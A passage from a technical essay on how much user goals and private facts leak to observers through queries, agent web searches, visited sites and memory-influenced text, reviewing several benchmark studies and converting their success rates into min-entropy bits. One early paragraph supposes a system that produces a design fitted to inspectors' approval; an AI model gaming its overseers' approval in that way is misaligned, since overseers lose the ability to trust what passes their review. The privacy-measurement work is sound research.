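An observer with roughly the right assumptions can guess a person's goal well without solving Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. People make such guesses all the time. When Tsvilodub and colleagues asked 50 people why it was reasonable for a reply to offer one particular substitute, 43% of the explanations mentioned the customer's goals or preferences. Another 20% mentioned features that mattered for the goal, such as being cold and non-alcoholic.

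Language models have learned many of the same assumptions. In the same study, GPT-4o-mini, a small model even for its time, rated how well one item would replace another, and its ratings correlated with people's at 0.92. It was worse at suggesting why someone might be asking. Its suggestions stayed close to the item in the question, while people proposed more varied goals, often social ones. Still, a customer who relies on the theorem for privacy from a language model is probably making a mistake.

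By contrast, if Armstrong and Mindermann are right, a system trained only on crystals can't learn the missing assumptions just from people's queries, however many it sees. It might learn to predict every query and still have no reason to prefer "wants a light drone" to "hates light drones and always errs". That would give some protection to a secret defined as what people really want.

This ambiguity limits what an analyst can claim about people's goals more than it limits what an observer can do to them. It would not protect them from a system that uses its predictions. In Kumar and Garrabrant's transit example, the danger was a design that fits the inspectors' taste. A system that can predict which designs the inspectors will approve can produce such a design, whether it treats their approval as a wish, a habit or a mistake.

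### Queries that somebody else has rewritten

Many customer queries are rewritten before they reach an AI system. A sales engineer may turn a phone call into a specification, or software may tidy up a request. The channel then has two stages, from the goal to the original query and from the original query to the rewritten one.

If the rewriter sees only the original query, rewriting can't increase the leakage about the goal. Issa and colleagues require any sensible measure to reflect this, so that a chain leaks no more than either of its links. Min-entropy leakage meets this requirement only for the first link, but Espinoza and Smith prove that its maximum over all priors meets it for both. A rewriter with only two possible outputs therefore limits the leakage to at most 1 bit, however revealing the original queries are.

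Suppose the software replaces both "cheapest" and "lightest" with "standard battery" and passes on requests for long life at 37 °C unchanged. With four equally likely goals, the min-entropy leakage falls from 1.26 to 0.77 bits. But implant customers who ask for 37 °C are as exposed as before, since such a request still makes an implant 73% likely. Deleting the temperature would hide their goal better, but they might then get a battery that fails inside the body.

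Rewriting can increase the leakage if the rewriter knows more than the query contains. Suppose a sales engineer has spoken to the customers and adds "biocompatible casing" whenever somebody with an implant project asks for the lightest battery. The AI system can then identify those customers with certainty, and the leakage rises from 1.26 to 1.38 bits. Software can do the same by adding details from a customer's account or earlier conversations.

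A language model that rewrites queries may also add general knowledge about people. It might expand "37 °C" into "normal human body temperature, for safe use in a patient". If it does this to every such request, including those from customers who aren't building implants, the system learns nothing more about which customer wants what. But a designer trained only on crystals would learn that humans have a body temperature and that they put batteries inside patients, facts its builders tried to keep from it.

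## What experiments report under different definitions of the secret

A research agent, an AI system that looks things up for someone, turns a task into a series of web searches. The search provider sees the searches but not the task. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) tested what an observer in the provider's position can work out, measuring three definitions of the secret on the same searches.

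### Three secrets in the same searches

The MosaicLeaks benchmark has 1,001 research tasks, each a chain of two to seven questions in which later questions depend on earlier answers. Most chains mix questions about an invented company's private documents with questions about public web pages. For example, an agent might have to find out how much a retailer called Lee's Market grew its online traffic in 2020. The answer is 15%, and the agent must then find the year in which Instagram's share of some content was also 15%. An agent that searches the web for the retailer's traffic growth and then for Instagram and "15%" reveals the figure, although neither search contains the whole fact.

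The observer is a language model that sees only the web searches, in order. It tries to guess the research questions in the chain, which Gurung and colleagues call the agent's intent. It also tries to answer a list of private questions about the company. Finally, it tries to make true claims about the company without being given any questions. A judge, also a language model, compares the guesses with the truth. In the main evaluation, StepFun-3.5-Flash is both the observer and the judge.

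The table shows how often the observer succeeded at least once in a chain, for agents built on six models and tested on 344 chains.

| Model running the agent | Research question | Answer to a listed question | Unprompted claim | Any private fact, at least in part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 51.1% | 18.7% | 11.7% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.8% | 15.4% | 10.4% | 33.4% |
| StepFun-3.5-Flash | 53.8% | 17.5% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
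| GPT-OSS-20B | 42.2% | 21.8% | 14.6% | 42.9% |
| Chroma Context-1 | 25.3% | 5.7% | 3.3% | 19.1% |
| Gemma4-31B-IT | 25.8% | 6.2% | 2.3% | 9.7% |

The last column, "Privacy Leakage", is the main measure. It covers private facts but not the research questions. It also counts partial matches, such as the right figure with the wrong date, so for Qwen3-4B-Instruct it exceeds the sum of the previous two columns.

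Which model leaks most depends on how the secret is defined. StepFun-3.5-Flash reveals its research questions most often, while GPT-OSS-20B ranks fourth on that measure but leaks most on the other three. Chroma Context-1 has low leakage on all four measures, but it solves only 15.2% of the chains, compared with 63.6% for Gemma4-31B-IT. Its failures probably explain some of its low leakage, since an agent that never finds a private figure can't include it in a search.

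Listing the questions tells the observer which facts to look for, and Gurung and colleagues acknowledge that this slightly overstates the leakage. The observer's instructions also include two of the private facts as worked examples, one of which is that Lee's Market received 500 job applications in one quarter. An observer could answer the questions about these two facts without seeing any searches. The effect on the results is probably tiny, but a test with no searches would have measured it.

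### What counts as guessing the question

The judge grades guesses about the research questions from 1 to 5.

| Score | What the observer guessed |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing useful |
| 2 | Only the company or the general topic |
| 3 | Fragments of a question, but no whole question |
| 4 | One whole question |
| 5 | Two or more questions, or most of the chain |

Under the judge's instructions, a score of 4 or 5 counts as a leak. The observer may submit twice as many guesses as the chain has questions, so for a chain of three it gets six guesses and needs only one hit.

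Two questions count as the same if they ask about the same company or other entity, the same quantity or relation, and the same period or condition. The wording can differ, and the observer doesn't have to know the answer.

Because the company is part of the match, an agent can pass the test by leaving the company's name out of its searches. But a search provider may know which company it is billing and could fill in the name, so searches that count as safe in the benchmark might still reveal the question.

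The test also covers questions about public facts. One chain includes a question about which technology company disclosed a massive state-backed attack in January 2024. An agent trained to protect privacy searched for almost exactly that. The search seems to deserve at least a 4, yet Gurung and colleagues list the agent's searches as leaking nothing.

A research question is also only the agent's immediate aim. Gurung and colleagues built the chains by looking for values that appear in two documents, and they say users are unlikely to ask such questions directly. The questions about Lee's Market and Instagram, for example, had no common purpose behind them. The 51.1% figure is therefore closer to a success rate for guessing that a customer asked for the lightest battery than for guessing that the customer is building a drone.

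### Training against one secret

Gurung and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct by reinforcement learning. They first rewarded it only for task performance, which meant searching the right source and choosing the right document. The share of chains it solved rose from 48.7% to 59.3%, but the headline leakage also rose, from 34.0% to 51.8%. The trained agent sent 7.4 web searches per chain instead of 3.8, which gave the observer more searches to draw inferences from.

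A separate training run added a penalty for leaks. A small classifier estimated the probability that a batch of searches revealed a private fact, either alone or together with earlier searches. This privacy-aware training cut the headline leakage to 6.5%, and the agent still solved 58.1% of the chains. The agent sent 5.1 searches per chain, so the reduction did not come from searching less. The share of searches that named the company fell from 42.9% before training to 16.8%, and the share that contained a percentage fell from 17.3% to 5.3%.

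The penalty targeted private facts and protected research questions less well than those facts. The observer guessed at least one research question in 51.1% of chains before training, 63.5% after training for the task alone, and 24.2% after privacy-aware training, which is nearly four times the headline leakage for the same searches.

Gurung and colleagues also tried two simpler penalties. One was based on each batch of searches alone, and the other only on what each batch added to the earlier ones. The headline leakage was almost the same, at 15.1% and 14.5%, but the observer guessed a research question in 35.6% of chains under the first penalty and 27.2% under the second.

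### A second evaluator

The classifier learned from StepFun's verdicts, so the agent might have learned to write searches that score well specifically with StepFun. To check this, Gurung and colleagues reran the evaluation on the searches from 100 test chains, with Anthropic's Opus 4.7 replacing StepFun as both observer and judge. Each cell in the table gives StepFun's result and then Opus's.

| Secret | Untrained agent | Trained for the task alone | Privacy-aware training |
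|---|---|---|---|
| Any private fact, at least in part | 38.3% / 52.0% | 49.7% / 75.7% | 7.3% / 14.3% |
| Research question | 51.3% / 96.3% | 71.0% / 99.0% | 19.0% / 75.7% |
| Answer to a listed question | 19.0% / 18.0% | 27.3% / 29.3% | 5.7% / 2.3% |
| Unprompted claim | 11.7% / 23.0% | 17.3% / 38.3% | 0.7% / 3.3% |

The three agents rank in the same order under both evaluators for every secret, which is good evidence that privacy-aware training helps, but the size of the benefit depends on the evaluator. For research questions, the training reduces the observer's success rate by 63% with StepFun as the evaluator and by only 21% with Opus. A company that wanted to hide what it was researching might be satisfied with the first result but not the second.

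The evaluators also differ in which secret is harder for them to learn. StepFun finds answers to listed questions more often than it makes true unprompted claims about the untrained agent's company, and Opus does the opposite. Gurung and colleagues call unprompted claims the strongest form of leakage, yet these claims are not always the rarest, perhaps partly because the judge has a longer list of facts to compare them with.

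Gurung and colleagues measured agreement between the evaluators on another 300 runs, using a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.74 for listed answers, 0.50 for unprompted claims and 0.39 for the five-point intent scale, even though the version used for the scale counts near misses as partial agreement. The average intent score was 3.27 for StepFun and 4.40 for Opus. These averages fall on either side of the cut-off of 4, so a moderate difference in scores can become a large difference in leakage.

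The evaluators therefore agree least on the secret that most resembles a human goal. Deciding whether two questions are the same takes judgement, whereas a percentage is usually either right or wrong. Since each evaluator both guesses and grades, the results don't show whether Opus guesses better or grades more generously. No people checked the verdicts, so it is unclear which evaluator is more accurate.

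### Prompts and traits from the sites an agent visits

An internet provider usually can't read encrypted searches, but it can often see which sites an agent visits. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the names of those sites reveal. The agents in the study visited 70 to 140 sites for each request.

Under the first definition, the secret is the user's prompt. The observer, GPT-4o, was given five example prompts with the sites they led to, and then reconstructed 20 new prompts from their sites. Another language model scored each reconstruction against the original on several scales from 0 to 1. The averages were 0.77 for having the same kind of task, 0.74 for using the same kind of source, and 0.52 for being about the same things. The same reconstructions averaged 0.42 when a model rated only their overall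 similarity to the originals.

Jeong and colleagues prefer the detailed scores because they care about what an agent would do with the prompt. In their example, a question comparing Italian and Spanish visas for digital nomads becomes a question about work visas in southern Europe. The wording is quite different, but both questions send the agent to similar government sites. This standard merges goals that a finer list would separate, and it suits an observer who only needs the general subject.

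Jeong and colleagues summarize the result as recovering over 73% of the "functional and domain knowledge" in the prompts. This figure is an average similarity, not the share of prompts recovered. An average of 0.77 could mean that the observer got 77% of the prompts exactly right and the rest completely wrong, or that every guess was roughly right.

The results include no score for a blind guess, made without seeing any sites. With only 2% of the sites (one or two per prompt), the score for the kind of task was still 0.35. Tasks come in a few broad kinds, such as "learn", "compare" and "book", so always guessing "learn" would probably score above zero. Without the five examples, the observer scored 0.67 instead of 0.77. Some of that difference may come from learning what prompts in the collection are usually like, which is knowledge of the prior, not leakage from the sites.

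The second secret is a set of 32 lasting traits, such as age, religion and employment. Jeong and colleagues invented a week of browsing for each of a few dozen synthetic people and used a different scoring rule for each type of trait. The observer typically scored above 0.7 on 12 to 14 of a person's 32 traits, and on 19 at most.

These results also lack a blind-guess score for comparison, and that score could be high. The observer averaged 0.90 on whether a person was a military veteran. If nine in ten of the synthetic people are not veterans, always guessing "not a veteran" does equally well, and the browsing has leaked nothing by the min-entropy measure. For traits on a five-point scale, the score falls with the distance from the true answer, so an observer who always chose the middle would presumably score at least 0.75 whenever the truth was 2, 3 or 4. The count of 19 traits is therefore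 hard to interpret without the corresponding count for a blind guesser.

### Whether a fact was in the context

AI assistants often store memories about a user and put some of them in the model's context, the text it reads before it replies. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) define the secret as whether a particular memory was in the context when the model wrote a routine text, such as an email. This secret has only two values and doesn't include what the memory says.

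The researchers used 15 memories from one user's profile and had Claude Opus 4.6 write texts with different selections of them. They then trained a small language model, the observer, to predict from a text whether Claude had been given a particular memory. It predicted yes for 63.8% of the texts written with the memory and 31.9% of those written without it. The difference between the two rates, 0.319, is the observer's *advantage*. The baseline is zero, because guessing without reading the texts would produce the same rate of yes answers for both groups.

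Fairoze and colleagues compared their trained observer with a language model that looks for the memory in the wording of the text, as most privacy tests do. The language model's advantage was only 0.058. In one email about the user's productivity at work, both detected a memory about taking four days off to attend court, because the email mentions it. Only the trained observer detected that the context also contained a memory about two books on adoption, which the email never mentions.

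Information flows in the opposite direction from the battery example, because the AI system already has the secret and an outsider reads its output. The outsider also has to know which memory to test for, so one who had never thought of the adoption books would first need a list of possible memories.

### Looking for the purpose behind a request

Other recent work tries to get closer to what a person ultimately wants. *AURA* (2026) tests whether a system can find the need behind queries whose literal wording deliberately hides it. But the system can use tools to look up things such as the person's unspoken goal, so its success doesn't measure what the query alone reveals.

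Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, study what outsiders can learn about a user from the choices of that user's AI agent. For example, an agent that recommends vegetarian restaurants without being asked, and later picks vegetarian catering, probably has a record that its user is vegetarian. The observer gets credit for a claim only if it matches what the agent has stored and rests on a choice the observer saw, so lucky guesses don't count. This makes the score easier to trust than a bare success rate, but it isn't a Bayes vulnerability, which counts every correct guess.

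Dastidar (2026), in *Behind the Prompt*, argues that an observer can't identify an agent's intent from a single action, because a hidden instruction from the agent's operator could have produced the same action. Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar argument about people, and neither argument rules out good guesses by an observer.

### From success rates to bits

In MosaicLeaks, StepFun guessed at least one of the untrained agent's research questions in 51.1% of chains. The min-entropy leakage also depends on StepFun's blind success rate, which is how often it would have guessed a question without observing the agent. If the blind rate were 0.1%, the leakage would be log₂(0.511 / 0.001), or 9.0 bits. At a blind rate of 25% it would be 1.0 bit, and at 51.1% it would be zero.

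The blind rate depends on which questions the observer considers possible and how common each one is. Free text has no fixed list of possible questions, so the benchmark's 51.1% doesn't correspond to any particular number of bits.

Another problem with the success rates for listed questions is that they count chains with at least one right answer. If each chain has eight private questions, a rate of 18.7% could mean that the observer answers anywhere from 2.3% to 18.7% of the questions correctly. The observer may also decline to answer, whereas Bayes vulnerability assumes that it always makes its best guess.

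A comparison between two agents needs less information. If the chains, the evaluator and the number of guesses are the same, so is the blind rate, and it cancels when one leakage is subtracted from the other:

difference in leakage = log₂ [ success rate with the first agent / success rate with the second ]

By this formula, privacy-aware training reduces the min-entropy leakage about research questions by log₂(51.3 / 19.0), or 1.43 bits, with StepFun's figures and by log₂(96.3 / 75.7), or 0.35 bits, with Opus's. Neither result gives the number of bits that still leak.

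The published rates also suggest a minimum for the leakage. Seeing the searches shouldn't make a sensible observer worse at guessing, so its blind rate should be no higher than its lowest rate with any set of searches for the same chains. When Gurung and colleagues deleted all names from the privacy-trained agent's searches, StepFun guessed a research question in 4.7% of chains. If its blind rate is no higher than that, the untrained agent's searches leak at least log₂(51.1 / 4.7), or 3.4 bits. This minimum applies only to an observer that has as little information about the company as StepFun and isn't misled by the deletions.

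A higher success rate doesn't always mean more bits, because a lenient judge also accepts more blind guesses. If Opus accepted 60% of blind guesses, its 96.3% success rate would amount to only 0.68 bits. The blind test therefore has to use the same judge as the real test.

The study of memories comes much closer to giving bits, because its two rates form a complete channel.

| Memory | Observer says "present" | Observer says "absent" |
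|---|---|---|
| In the context | 0.638 | 0.362 |
| Not in the context | 0.319 | 0.681 |

The largest entries in each column add up to 1.319, so the maximal leakage of the observer's verdict is log₂ 1.319, or 0.40 bits. For any yes-or-no verdict of this kind, the maximal leakage is log₂(1 + advantage), which gives 0.08 bits for the model that checks only the wording. The text itself may leak more than either observer can detect.

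The min-entropy leakage also depends on how often the memory was present, which Fairoze and colleagues don't report. If it was present half the time, the leakage is the full 0.40 bits. If it was present in less than a third of cases, the best guess is "absent" whatever the observer says, so the leakage is zero. The leakage is also zero if the memory was present in more than about 65% of cases, because the best guess is then always "present".

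In another experiment, Fairoze and colleagues gave models a secret number with randomly drawn digits and told them to protect it. Every four-digit number had a probability of 1 in 10,000. A trained observer read Claude Opus 4.6's replies to ordinary requests and named the whole number 82% of the time. The min-entropy leakage is log₂(0.82 / 0.0001), or 13.0 of a possible 13.3 bits. This is easy to calculate because the researchers fixed both the possible values and the prior. They note that their approach assumes a finite set of values and leave free-text secrets to later work.

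*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports some results that convert to bits and some that don't. An observer inferred what users had asked an agent from the links the agent chose to follow. The main score is F1, which combines the share of the observer's guesses that are right with the share of the true concepts that it finds. F1 was 0.89 for the concepts in a query and 0.80 for the user's profile. These scores don't convert to bits because F1 is not the probability of a correct guess. In a smaller test with four options, the observer identified the right one in 93.8% of the trials that gave it any signal. If the four options were equally likely, that is 1.91 bits out of a possible 2.

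A study that wanted to report bits about people's goals would have to publish the following:

- the list of possible goals, or the exact rule for deciding when two descriptions state the same goal
- how common each goal is among the cases tested
- the observer's success rate with and without the queries, with the same judge and the same number of guesses
- a best guess for every case, including those in which the observer would prefer not to answer
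- how many queries the observer saw, and whether each result is for a query, a task or a person

These are enough to calculate min-entropy leakage. Calculating Shannon leakage also requires the probabilities of the queries for each goal, or at least a table showing, for each true goal, how often the observer guessed each of the possible goals. The table alone gives only the leakage of the guesses, which can't exceed that of the queries.

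The blind test takes the least work of any item on the list. Gurung and colleagues could run it by giving the observer no searches. They could also give it searches from a different chain about the same company, to separate information about the task from information about the company. Fairoze and colleagues ran a similar check by training copies of their number-guessing observers on shuffled secrets, and the copies' advantage was at most 0.02.
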